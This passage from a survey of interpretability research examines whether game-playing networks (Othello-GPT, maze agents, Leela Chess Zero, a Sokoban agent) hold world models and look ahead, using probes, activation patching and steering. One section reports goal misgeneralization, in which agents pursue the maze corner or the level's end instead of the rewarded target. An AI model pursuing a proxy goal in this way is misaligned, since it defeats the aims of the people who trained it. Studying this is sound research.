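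The similarity between the models' activations makes it unlikely that the original finding was a quirk of one network or one kind of probe. But this comparison isn't an intervention, so it doesn't show that the other models use a board, and two networks could also have similar activations because they learned the same shortcuts. After the same training, the models were worse at producing two moves in a row than one, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%. The second move has to fit the board that the first one creates, so this test comes a little closer to testing a transition model. However, a network that adds its first move to the list and starts again only needs to track the current board.

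Adam Karvonen extended the approach to a language model that plays chess. According to *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), Karvonen used linear probes and contrastive activations, which are differences between a network's activations on contrasting inputs, and found structured representations of the state of the game.

### Many local rules or one algorithm

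The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but not how it computes one. In 2024, another group of researchers studied its individual neurons to find out. They started with the patterns that make a move legal, in which a line of opposing discs runs from an empty square to one of the player's own discs. From an empty corner, the line can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing discs, which gives 18 patterns. There are 1,036 patterns across the whole board.

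The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and tested it on 60,000 boards. They scored it with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is how often one of the neuron's patterns is present when the neuron is on, and the recall $R$ is how often the neuron is on when such a pattern is present. They found 610 neurons with an $F_1$ above 0.99. In three of the later layers, the neurons that each served a single move covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns at this standard. With a threshold of 0.9 and all neurons included, coverage rose to 90.6%.

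The researchers then ablated these neurons. In most of the later layers, this lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. In the final layer it raised the probability by 15 points, so the neurons there normally make legal moves less likely. This may help even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

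The rules for working out who owns each disc are less exact. Suppose the opponent plays on A4, at the edge of the board, and B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs", which is right if the move captured discs along that row. If B4 or C4 is still "mine", the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct it. The represented owner of a tile often changed back and forth from layer to layer. The researchers also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners, for instance, are rarely legal early on. Their best guess was that the network is a *bag of heuristics*, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

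Others replied that an eight-layer network could hardly work without heuristics, meaning rules that are usually right. The obvious way to compute an Othello board is to play through the moves in order, because which discs a move captures depends on who already owns them. But a game can have 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers. If the board after move 20 is complete only in the sixth layer, the calculation for move 21 can't use it until the seventh. The network therefore has to process many moves at once with incomplete information, and heuristics are a sensible way to do that.

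A large collection of local rules can also have a short description. A program that checks every tile in every direction needs only a few lines of code, but a processor running it carries out a long series of small checks. If separate circuits did all the checks at the same time, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated local rules. The standard solution among computer scientists who study circuits is to count a family of circuits as one algorithm if a single program can generate all of them.

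This reply is strongest for the legal moves. One sentence states the rule behind all 1,036 patterns, so neurons that detect most of them amount to a parallel implementation of that rule. The reply is weaker for the ownership of discs, because nobody has written down a short rule that generates the network's guesses and their corrections. One test would be to take a rule such as the one for A4 and check whether the network has its counterpart at every equivalent tile. A network that had learned a compact algorithm should have nearly all of these counterparts, while one that had learned separate heuristics would probably be missing some.

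Later studies have begun to collect the rules automatically. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits the network's neurons with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Zhang (2026) reports in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* that small trees describe nearly half the neurons in one late layer fairly well.

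Zhang studied a smaller network that plays on a six-by-six board, and split each layer's activity into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. Simple combinations of facts about the game described 58.1% of the features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last. The later features may not be simple rules, but Zhang's further tests suggest that the low figure is partly due to the list of facts, which lacked what was needed to describe 13% to 20% of the features.

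Local rules and a state representation are compatible explanations of Othello-GPT. One set of local rules computes the board, and another uses the board to identify legal moves. Neither set involves planning. The training games were random, so planning ahead or favoring some legal moves over others would not have improved the network's predictions.

### Changing where a maze agent goes

An agent that navigates has a goal as well as a map, and researchers can edit either. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues is a useful subject because its training left unclear whether its goal was the cheese that served as its reward or the top-right corner of the maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent kept running to the corner.

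| In training | At test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests earns a reward, and keys are scarce | Keys are plentiful and chests scarce | Tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests |

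Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's paths. The first is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the second is a mixture of fixed policies that don't optimize anything. If the agent earns little reward but its paths are more probable under the first mixture, it has misgeneralized its goal. Like the definition of Shah and colleagues, this one concerns only behavior. The agent collected the coin far more reliably at test when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place.

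Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a version of the maze agent trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after they controlled for route length. A planner that compared routes would have no reason to use this distance, so the choice seems to depend partly on a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese.

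About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that marked the position of the cheese, and patched them with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The second figure is a control for effects of the patch that are unrelated to the cheese's position.

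Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways to track it. The control is also looser than these averages may suggest, since at 0.647 per move an agent would complete a ten-move route without a detour only about 1% of the time.

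Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between an agent's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to do so.

All of these edits change the agent's goal but not its information about the walls. A planner would respond to such an edit, but so would an agent that had learned a rule for following corridors toward a marked spot. To test for a map, a researcher has to change the network's information about where the agent can go.

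### Opening a passage in a represented maze

Spies and colleagues did this with two transformers that read a maze as text and write out the route. The text lists the open passages between neighboring cells, each followed by a semicolon, and then gives a start and a target. In the first layer, the transformers gather information about each passage at the semicolon after it. The researchers split the activations there into features, much as Zhang did for Othello, and found features that represented particular passages.

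One network represented each passage in a maze with a single feature. Switching on the feature for a passage that didn't exist often made the network produce a route that fitted the altered maze. The training mazes had no loops, so an extra passage could create a maze with two routes to the target, which the network had not seen in training.

Adding a passage worked more often than removing one. To test removal, Spies and colleagues included an extra passage in the text and switched off its feature. Removal may have worked less often because the network also stores information about the passage elsewhere, so switching off one feature does not erase it.

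The second network used two features for each passage, one specific to that passage and one shared by all of them. Switching on the specific feature worked in 35% of cases. Removing it never worked, but only because this network could not handle text with more passages than it had seen in training. It could sometimes use an extra passage when an edit added one, so its difficulty was partly in reading longer text rather than in finding routes.

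A passage determines where a move leads, so these edits change transition information, as blocking a cell does in the nine-cell grid. They show that this information affects the route. However, the text already contained the whole map, so the network did not have to discover the layout. The edits also do not show how the network gets from a list of passages to a route. It could try out paths internally or do some quite different calculation.

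### Side effects and rival explanations

Stronger edits to a network make it harder to know what has changed. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on more than one version of Othello, notes that editing every layer has the strongest effect but may go too far. It also finds that a probe trained on the classic game can edit boards in a variant about as accurately as the variant's own probe, even though the two probes' directions are only moderately similar. An edit can therefore succeed with a direction that only roughly matches the network's own encoding.

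Failed edits are just as hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had little success when they used linear probes to edit maze transformers. Spies and colleagues think this was because editing along a probe's direction also changed the feature that all passages share. An edit may also fail because it is made too late, as in the last layers of Othello-GPT, or because the network still has another copy of the information.

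Even a clean edit is compatible with several mechanisms. Suppose an agent on the nine-cell grid stores two action tables, one for when the top-middle cell is open and one for when it is blocked. If a researcher changes the agent's activations from "open" to "blocked", the agent switches tables and takes the detour, just as a planner would. The edit shows that the represented state affects the action, but not that the agent predicts any next state. Edits that create new combinations, like the unreachable Othello boards, are strong evidence against complete tables but much weaker evidence against local rules, which can apply to a new board one piece at a time.

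### Whether the test assumes its conclusion

Researchers usually accept that a representation is a world model if, after they edit it, the agent acts consistently with the edit, as though the world itself had changed. But Richens and Everitt proved, for their setting, that an agent that decides well after every such change must have a causal model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* therefore objects that requiring consistent responses assumes a world model from the start, so using them to establish one risks circular reasoning.

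Researchers test whether networks respond consistently instead of assuming it, so this objection isn't decisive. Networks can fail the test, as the one-layer Othello networks did, and a test isn't circular just because only systems with a certain property can pass it. If a network passes, the theorem may strengthen the conclusion by showing how much information consistent behavior requires. But the theorem applies only loosely, because it concerns changes to the environment, not to activations. It also requires good decisions after every change, while an experiment that flips single discs tests only a small sample of the possible changes.

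The objection applies more strongly to how researchers choose and interpret their edits. Li and colleagues reported the starting layer that gave the best results, and Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of their edits to increase the effect. If researchers keep the edits that produce consistent behavior, some of the consistency comes from the selection. They can reduce this problem by settling on a method before testing it on new cases.

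### Whether an edit lasts

Most of these experiments examine only the next output. If a system plans by chaining predictions together, a change to its current state should also affect its later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, three models that predict what an agent will see next and use their own predictions as input for later ones. The researchers let a model predict four steps, edited it once at the fifth, and then let it run for eight more.

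In their main test, Yao and colleagues patched in activations the model had computed from the real observation. When STORM predicted scenes from the game CoinRun, the patch raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the patch and 61.3% without it. Across three models and three tasks, the patch improved later predictions in all nine combinations, but in five the benefit shrank as the predictions reached further ahead.

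They also tried ten methods that estimate the correction without access to the real observation. The best of these outperformed patching in only one of the nine combinations, and many effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

Yao and colleagues restored parts of each model to their unedited values to find out which parts carried an edit's effect into later predictions. The effect passed through the latest generated image in DIAMOND, the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and both in STORM. All three models have a transition model by design, so if an edit faded in some other agent, that would be poor evidence that the agent lacks a transition model. Edits may fade partly because most methods fit them to correct only the current prediction. When Yao and colleagues trained an edit to improve the next four predictions as well, its effects lasted somewhat better, most clearly for DIAMOND on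 a pole-balancing task.

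## Evidence of look-ahead in a chess network

Looking ahead helps in chess played to win, unlike in the random games that Othello-GPT learned from, since many chess moves are good only because of what they make possible later. Researchers have therefore tested for look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that is one of the strongest chess engines. Like KataGo, Leela normally combines a tree search with a policy network, which guides the search by giving each legal move a probability. If researchers switch off the search and take the most probable move, any look-ahead has to happen inside the network, in a single pass through its layers.

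The policy network receives the whole board, so it doesn't have to work out where the pieces are. It is unclear whether it represents future moves and whether those representations affect its choice. Its training doesn't settle this because, like the network that copied Stockfish, it learned from the results of a search.

The network is strong even without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of recent Leela networks. One of them solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles without search and earned an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 2374 in a tournament against other searchless programs.

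### A knight sacrifice

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses this puzzle as an example. White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7. This opens the column in front of the king, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

The first move puts the knight on g6, the second captures it there, and the third brings the rook to h4, giving mate. Without that mate, the knight move would lose a piece. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4, an empty square that is not involved in the knight move.

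Leela's design makes this easier to test. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million weights in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the piece's starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

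### Choosing hard puzzles and altering the boards

Many puzzles are easy to solve by recognizing a familiar shape. To remove these, Jenner and colleagues compared Leela with a much smaller network of 390,000 weights. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%.
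- Leela gave each of those moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so the reply was fairly predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

Activation patching also needs a second board to copy activations from. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the alterations that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly changed the small network's probability for it. From these they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. In the example, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the king, so a piece there would block the rook's mate. The small network fails to detect this kind of detail, so patching can locate the activations that Leela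 uses to detect it.

### Information on the third-move square

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how much this reduced the *log odds* of the correct move. For a move with probability $p$, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% gives log odds of 0, and 90% gives about 2.2. The same reduction in log odds therefore lowers the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability.

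| Reduction in log odds | Probability falls from 50% to | Probability falls from 90% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.50 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, patching the first move's destination had the largest effect, because the network reads the move's score from that square. More surprisingly, patching the third move's destination at layer 10, in the middle of the network, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55.

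In the example, h4 is empty on both boards, so any difference between its activations at layer 10 must come from something the earlier layers computed and stored there, such as whether a rook on h4 would give mate.

### How the information reaches the first move

*Attention heads* move information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head calculates a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. The network has 360 heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

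When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's, or from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

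Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head, for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. In puzzles longer than three moves, they blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They kept the connection to that piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. Of the study's results, this comes closest to evidence of a transition model, because it concerns what a piece could do from a square it has not reached.

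Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. Given the first move's destination, the probe compares the activations there with those at every other square and picks the best match. It was right 92% of the time at layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

### What the selected puzzles can show

This is good evidence that Leela sometimes uses information about a later move. It is weak evidence of how often Leela does so, because the puzzles are a small and unusual sample. Jenner writes in a forum post about the paper that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

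The selected puzzles also contained more sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the first move's destination in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in the remaining 17%, where removing the single weight in L12H12 even had less effect than removing all the other weights in that head.

Two other choices limit what the results can show about generality. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not examine look-ahead in positions where the network goes wrong. They also kept only altered boards that Leela reacted to, so its sensitivity to these alterations does not measure how well it handles new ones. However, they set their thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the patching or probe results.

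### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes still located the seventh move's destination more accurately than probes on an untrained network did, but their accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

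The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz grouped puzzles by whether successive moves land on the same square. In the table, each letter stands for a destination square, and C is where the player's later move lands.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
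| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The knight sacrifice is an example of AAC. The same ordering appeared whether the three moves were the first to third, the third to fifth or the fifth to seventh, which suggests the network reuses some of its mechanisms at different look-ahead distances.

The look-ahead mechanism is fairly specialized. L12H12 mattered most in AAC positions, especially those that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

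Cruz could detect the opponent's replies in the activations with probes, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when the player's own moves landed on other squares. This is surprising because an ordinary chess search would depend on the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much calculation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

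Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. Some of this shift is automatic because the probabilities must add up to one, so the result doesn't show that the network compares the two outcomes as a search would. But it suggests that information about two different futures can affect the output at the same time. This matters because, as Jenner's post points out, a network could look ahead along one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line failed, without ever comparing lines.

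### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed individual decisions through BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with features, much as Zhang did for Othello, and changed the features to see which ones affected a move.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. They found features that represent why the queen move works, along with one that seems to make the network too cautious.

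| Change to the network | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry a white bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Make h7 appear defended by a black rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The first two edits change the probability in the direction expected from the rules of chess. The bishop stops the king from taking the queen, and a rook defending h7 could capture the queen. The g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues trace the pawn's influence on the probability to features for defending White's queen and king, and conclude that the network gives too much weight to defense in this position.

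All these features describe the current board, mainly which pieces attack or defend which squares. A network could combine them to recognize a checkmate without representing the board after the queen has moved. Lin and colleagues say that in another position they recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported, along with more of the steps involved. This is limited evidence, from one position, that the effect is not limited to the older network.

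The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves had little overlap. Shared features made up only 7% of the combined set on average, and under 2% when the network strongly favored one move. The network therefore seems to evaluate alternative moves largely in parallel, unlike a conventional search, which tries one line after another.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

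Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at puzzles that the same network got wrong and found that it often ranked the right move first partway through its calculation.

They used the *logit lens*. To find out which move the network favors after layer 8, for example, they switch off what every later layer adds and pass the result to the output stage. The resulting policies can play chess, and those from later layers play it better. In a tournament among the layers, the policy after layer 11 had a rating of 1117, the one after layer 13 had 1670, and the complete network had 2268.

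Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They applied the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the original filters. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the winning side.

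An early layer might find a solution by luck. Early layers tend to favor captures, and 78% of the correct moves in these puzzles are captures. The early and middle layers' move rankings also have almost no correlation with the final ranking. But luck in an early layer is a poor explanation for the 63.4% of forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first after the network's last attention step. In these puzzles, the network loses the solution only in the one remaining step, which processes each square separately.

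The signs of look-ahead are also present in the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the third move's destination has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Removing the single weight in L12H12 reduces the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights.
- A probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

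The interventions have somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move starts with a lower probability and so can fall less. Sandmann and colleagues also selected forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. In 29.9% of these, the move no longer ranked first after they removed the one weight in L12H12. In these cases, at least, look-ahead helped produce the solution that the final layer then dropped.

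### A late preference for safe moves

The correct move in a forgotten puzzle is usually forceful. It gives check 77% of the time, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68% of cases.

To see when this preference arises, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from an old version of Stockfish for concepts such as the safety of a player's king. Suppose a concept has the score $c(s)$ on the current board $s$ and $c(s_m)$ after move $m$. If the policy read from layer $\ell$ gives that move the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for the concept is

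$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)].$$

For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, the weighted average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. The early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

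Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They had calculated this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. At the strength that worked best on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The network normally solved 88.6% of the general set. With the shift, it solved another 519 but failed 129 that it had solved before.

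This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the edit only removes an obstacle to a solution the network already has. In the general set, the edit recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so a little under half of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to restore. The edit probably makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzles often reward aggression. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements the preference, and that Stockfish's concepts may not match the network's.

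On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average when Sandmann and colleagues ran it. The network would therefore have learned to play the solution if these positions had occurred in training, so a badly chosen training target doesn't explain the errors. A more likely explanation is that caution was usually right in the training positions, and the network applies it too widely.

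### Why finding an algorithm does not settle the behavior

Look-ahead can affect a move's probability without deciding which move the network plays. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose that after layer 13 a mating move has a score of 4 and a quiet move has a score of 3. If these are the only two moves, the network gives the mate a probability of 73%. The last layer then adds 0.5 to the mate's score and 2.5 to the quiet move's, which makes the scores 4.5 and 5.5 and lowers the mate's probability to 27%. A researcher who removed the look-ahead would see the mate's probability fall further and correctly conclude that look-ahead affects the output, but the network plays the quiet move with or without look-ahead.

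The grid agent in the opening section stored a complete map but took its moves from a table, so its predictions had no influence on its moves. Leela's look-ahead does influence its moves, but other preferences can outweigh it. To predict what the network will do, a researcher therefore needs to know both that it looks ahead and how look-ahead combines with these preferences. For the same reason, a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one.

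*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) found a similar pattern in BT4. When this network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time. Further training through self-play without search raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to as much as 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

By contrast, training on puzzles alone raised accuracy to 96.8%, but the network's rating fell by about 260 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. This shows that a network can become better at finding tactical solutions and much worse at chess. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of caution, since training only on puzzles could damage other skills too. Still, the late preferences that cause the network to fail some puzzles may well be useful in most games. Sandmann and colleagues likewise found that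 the final layer helps Leela's search on puzzles that the network solves, although it makes forgotten puzzles take more search to recover.

### Calculating moves or recognizing patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that none of the original results require the network to calculate ahead. It could instead have learned *multi-move patterns*. In the example, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the g8 square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as that the sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can block the check from h6.

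This explanation fits the main findings well. Information about h4 would matter because the pattern requires that the rook can move there. The probe would succeed because recognizing the pattern also gives the third move. Patching and probes can show that the network has this information and uses it, but not whether it got the information by working through the moves.

Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for any corner, for any pawn that cannot safely leave its column, or for more general cases. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to serve a wide range of positions. The commenter didn't accept that broad patterns amount to calculation, arguing that a player who calculates can find a combination unlike any seen before, and that this feels slow and effortful to people,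 while they recognize a familiar sacrifice at a glance.

Later evidence is mixed. Some heads follow piece movements, and Cruz found that the network handles third, fifth and seventh moves similarly. Both findings favor general machinery, and the similarity would not be expected if the network had memorized a separate pattern for every combination. But L12H12's preference for captures and checkmates suggests specialized patterns, and Cruz concedes that the results could come from either planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

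Maia-3, a related network that imitates human players, also seems to rely on particular tactics. Monroe and colleagues found features in it for forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) and pins. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the skill level that Maia-3 receives as an input and measured which attention heads then affected its moves. Their influence shifted toward deeper layers, by 0.88 layers for knight forks and about 0.5 for forks by other pieces. For checkmates, the shift exceeded that for the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. If the network used the deeper layers to calculate further ahead, we might expect the largest shift for the longest mates, but the type of tactic mattered more than the length of the line. This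 is only indirect evidence about Leela, which has a different training goal and no skill setting.

Leela's accuracy falls as mates get longer. Miłosz and colleagues report that BT4 solves 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A network that calculates a few moves ahead would show this decline, but so would one that recognizes patterns, because longer combinations are more varied and each one appears less often in training.

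A comparison by Monroe and colleagues suggests that even one-move look-ahead is incomplete in the policy network. They had a program try each legal move, used the same network to estimate the chance of winning from the resulting board, and played the move with the highest estimate. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 93.5% to 97.2% and the rating from 2374 to 2466. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the older network's win estimate was higher after the correct move than after the chosen one. The network can usually identify the better position once the move has been made, but its policy does not reliably use that ability when choosing a move.

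There is strong evidence that Leela's choices can depend on information about later moves, which is enough for look-ahead in the broad sense. The evidence for planning is much weaker, because nothing found so far shows the network forming candidate lines, evaluating where each one leads and choosing the best.

Leela's network predicts who will win as well as which move to play. The commenter proposed training a new network with one type of checkmate left out of the examples for predicting the winner but kept in those for choosing moves. This network should still recognize that the mate wins if it works through its own preferred moves and judges the final position, but not if it relies on having seen the pattern lead to a win. Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear, because the two outputs share most of their layers and a narrow pattern might carry over from one to the other without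 any calculation. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar combinations would no longer work and the network would have to take into account the new consequences of its moves.

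## How a Sokoban agent builds its plans

Researchers have traced planning in more detail in an agent that plays Sokoban than in any chess network. In this puzzle game, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight space.

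*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. It has a general design with no built-in search, and was meant to learn how to plan through model-free training. The most studied version has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels that match the layout of the board. Each layer updates every square using the three-by-three patch around it. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Because the layers are recurrent, the agent can keep working on the same plan from one move to the next. In training, it loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing a level.

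### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues argued that the DRC plans, partly on the grounds that it solved more levels when it had extra time. Researchers give it this time by repeatedly showing it the opening position and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

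The agent also takes extra time without being forced to. It sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step costs points. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these loops in one set of levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Several results suggest that the loops give the network time to compute:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
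- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced many of their loops with standing still.

This is good evidence that training taught the agent to delay, but it doesn't show what the agent does with the time. Extra time would help any calculation that takes several ticks. Information in the DRC travels mostly one square per layer, so even a fixed rule such as "don't push a box along a wall that has no target" might need several ticks to check a distant square. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes another possible explanation. In its mathematical model, thinking steps help because they change the agent's internal state, which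 triggers skills the agent already has. An agent could therefore improve with extra time without comparing the results of different moves.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a DRC agent. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

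The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels were up, down, left, right and never, and they came from what the agent went on to do. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than probes on the raw board, and the predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

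The raw-board probes are a limited control, because a probe given only one square has no information about nearby walls. They improved considerably when given a three-by-three patch, while the probes on the agent's activations hardly improved. This suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

To see plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the decoded plan increasingly matched the agent's later behavior. In individual levels, the plan's arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes a direct but impossible route was replaced by a longer one that worked. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates routes, but they are selected pictures and don't show how the network rejects a route.

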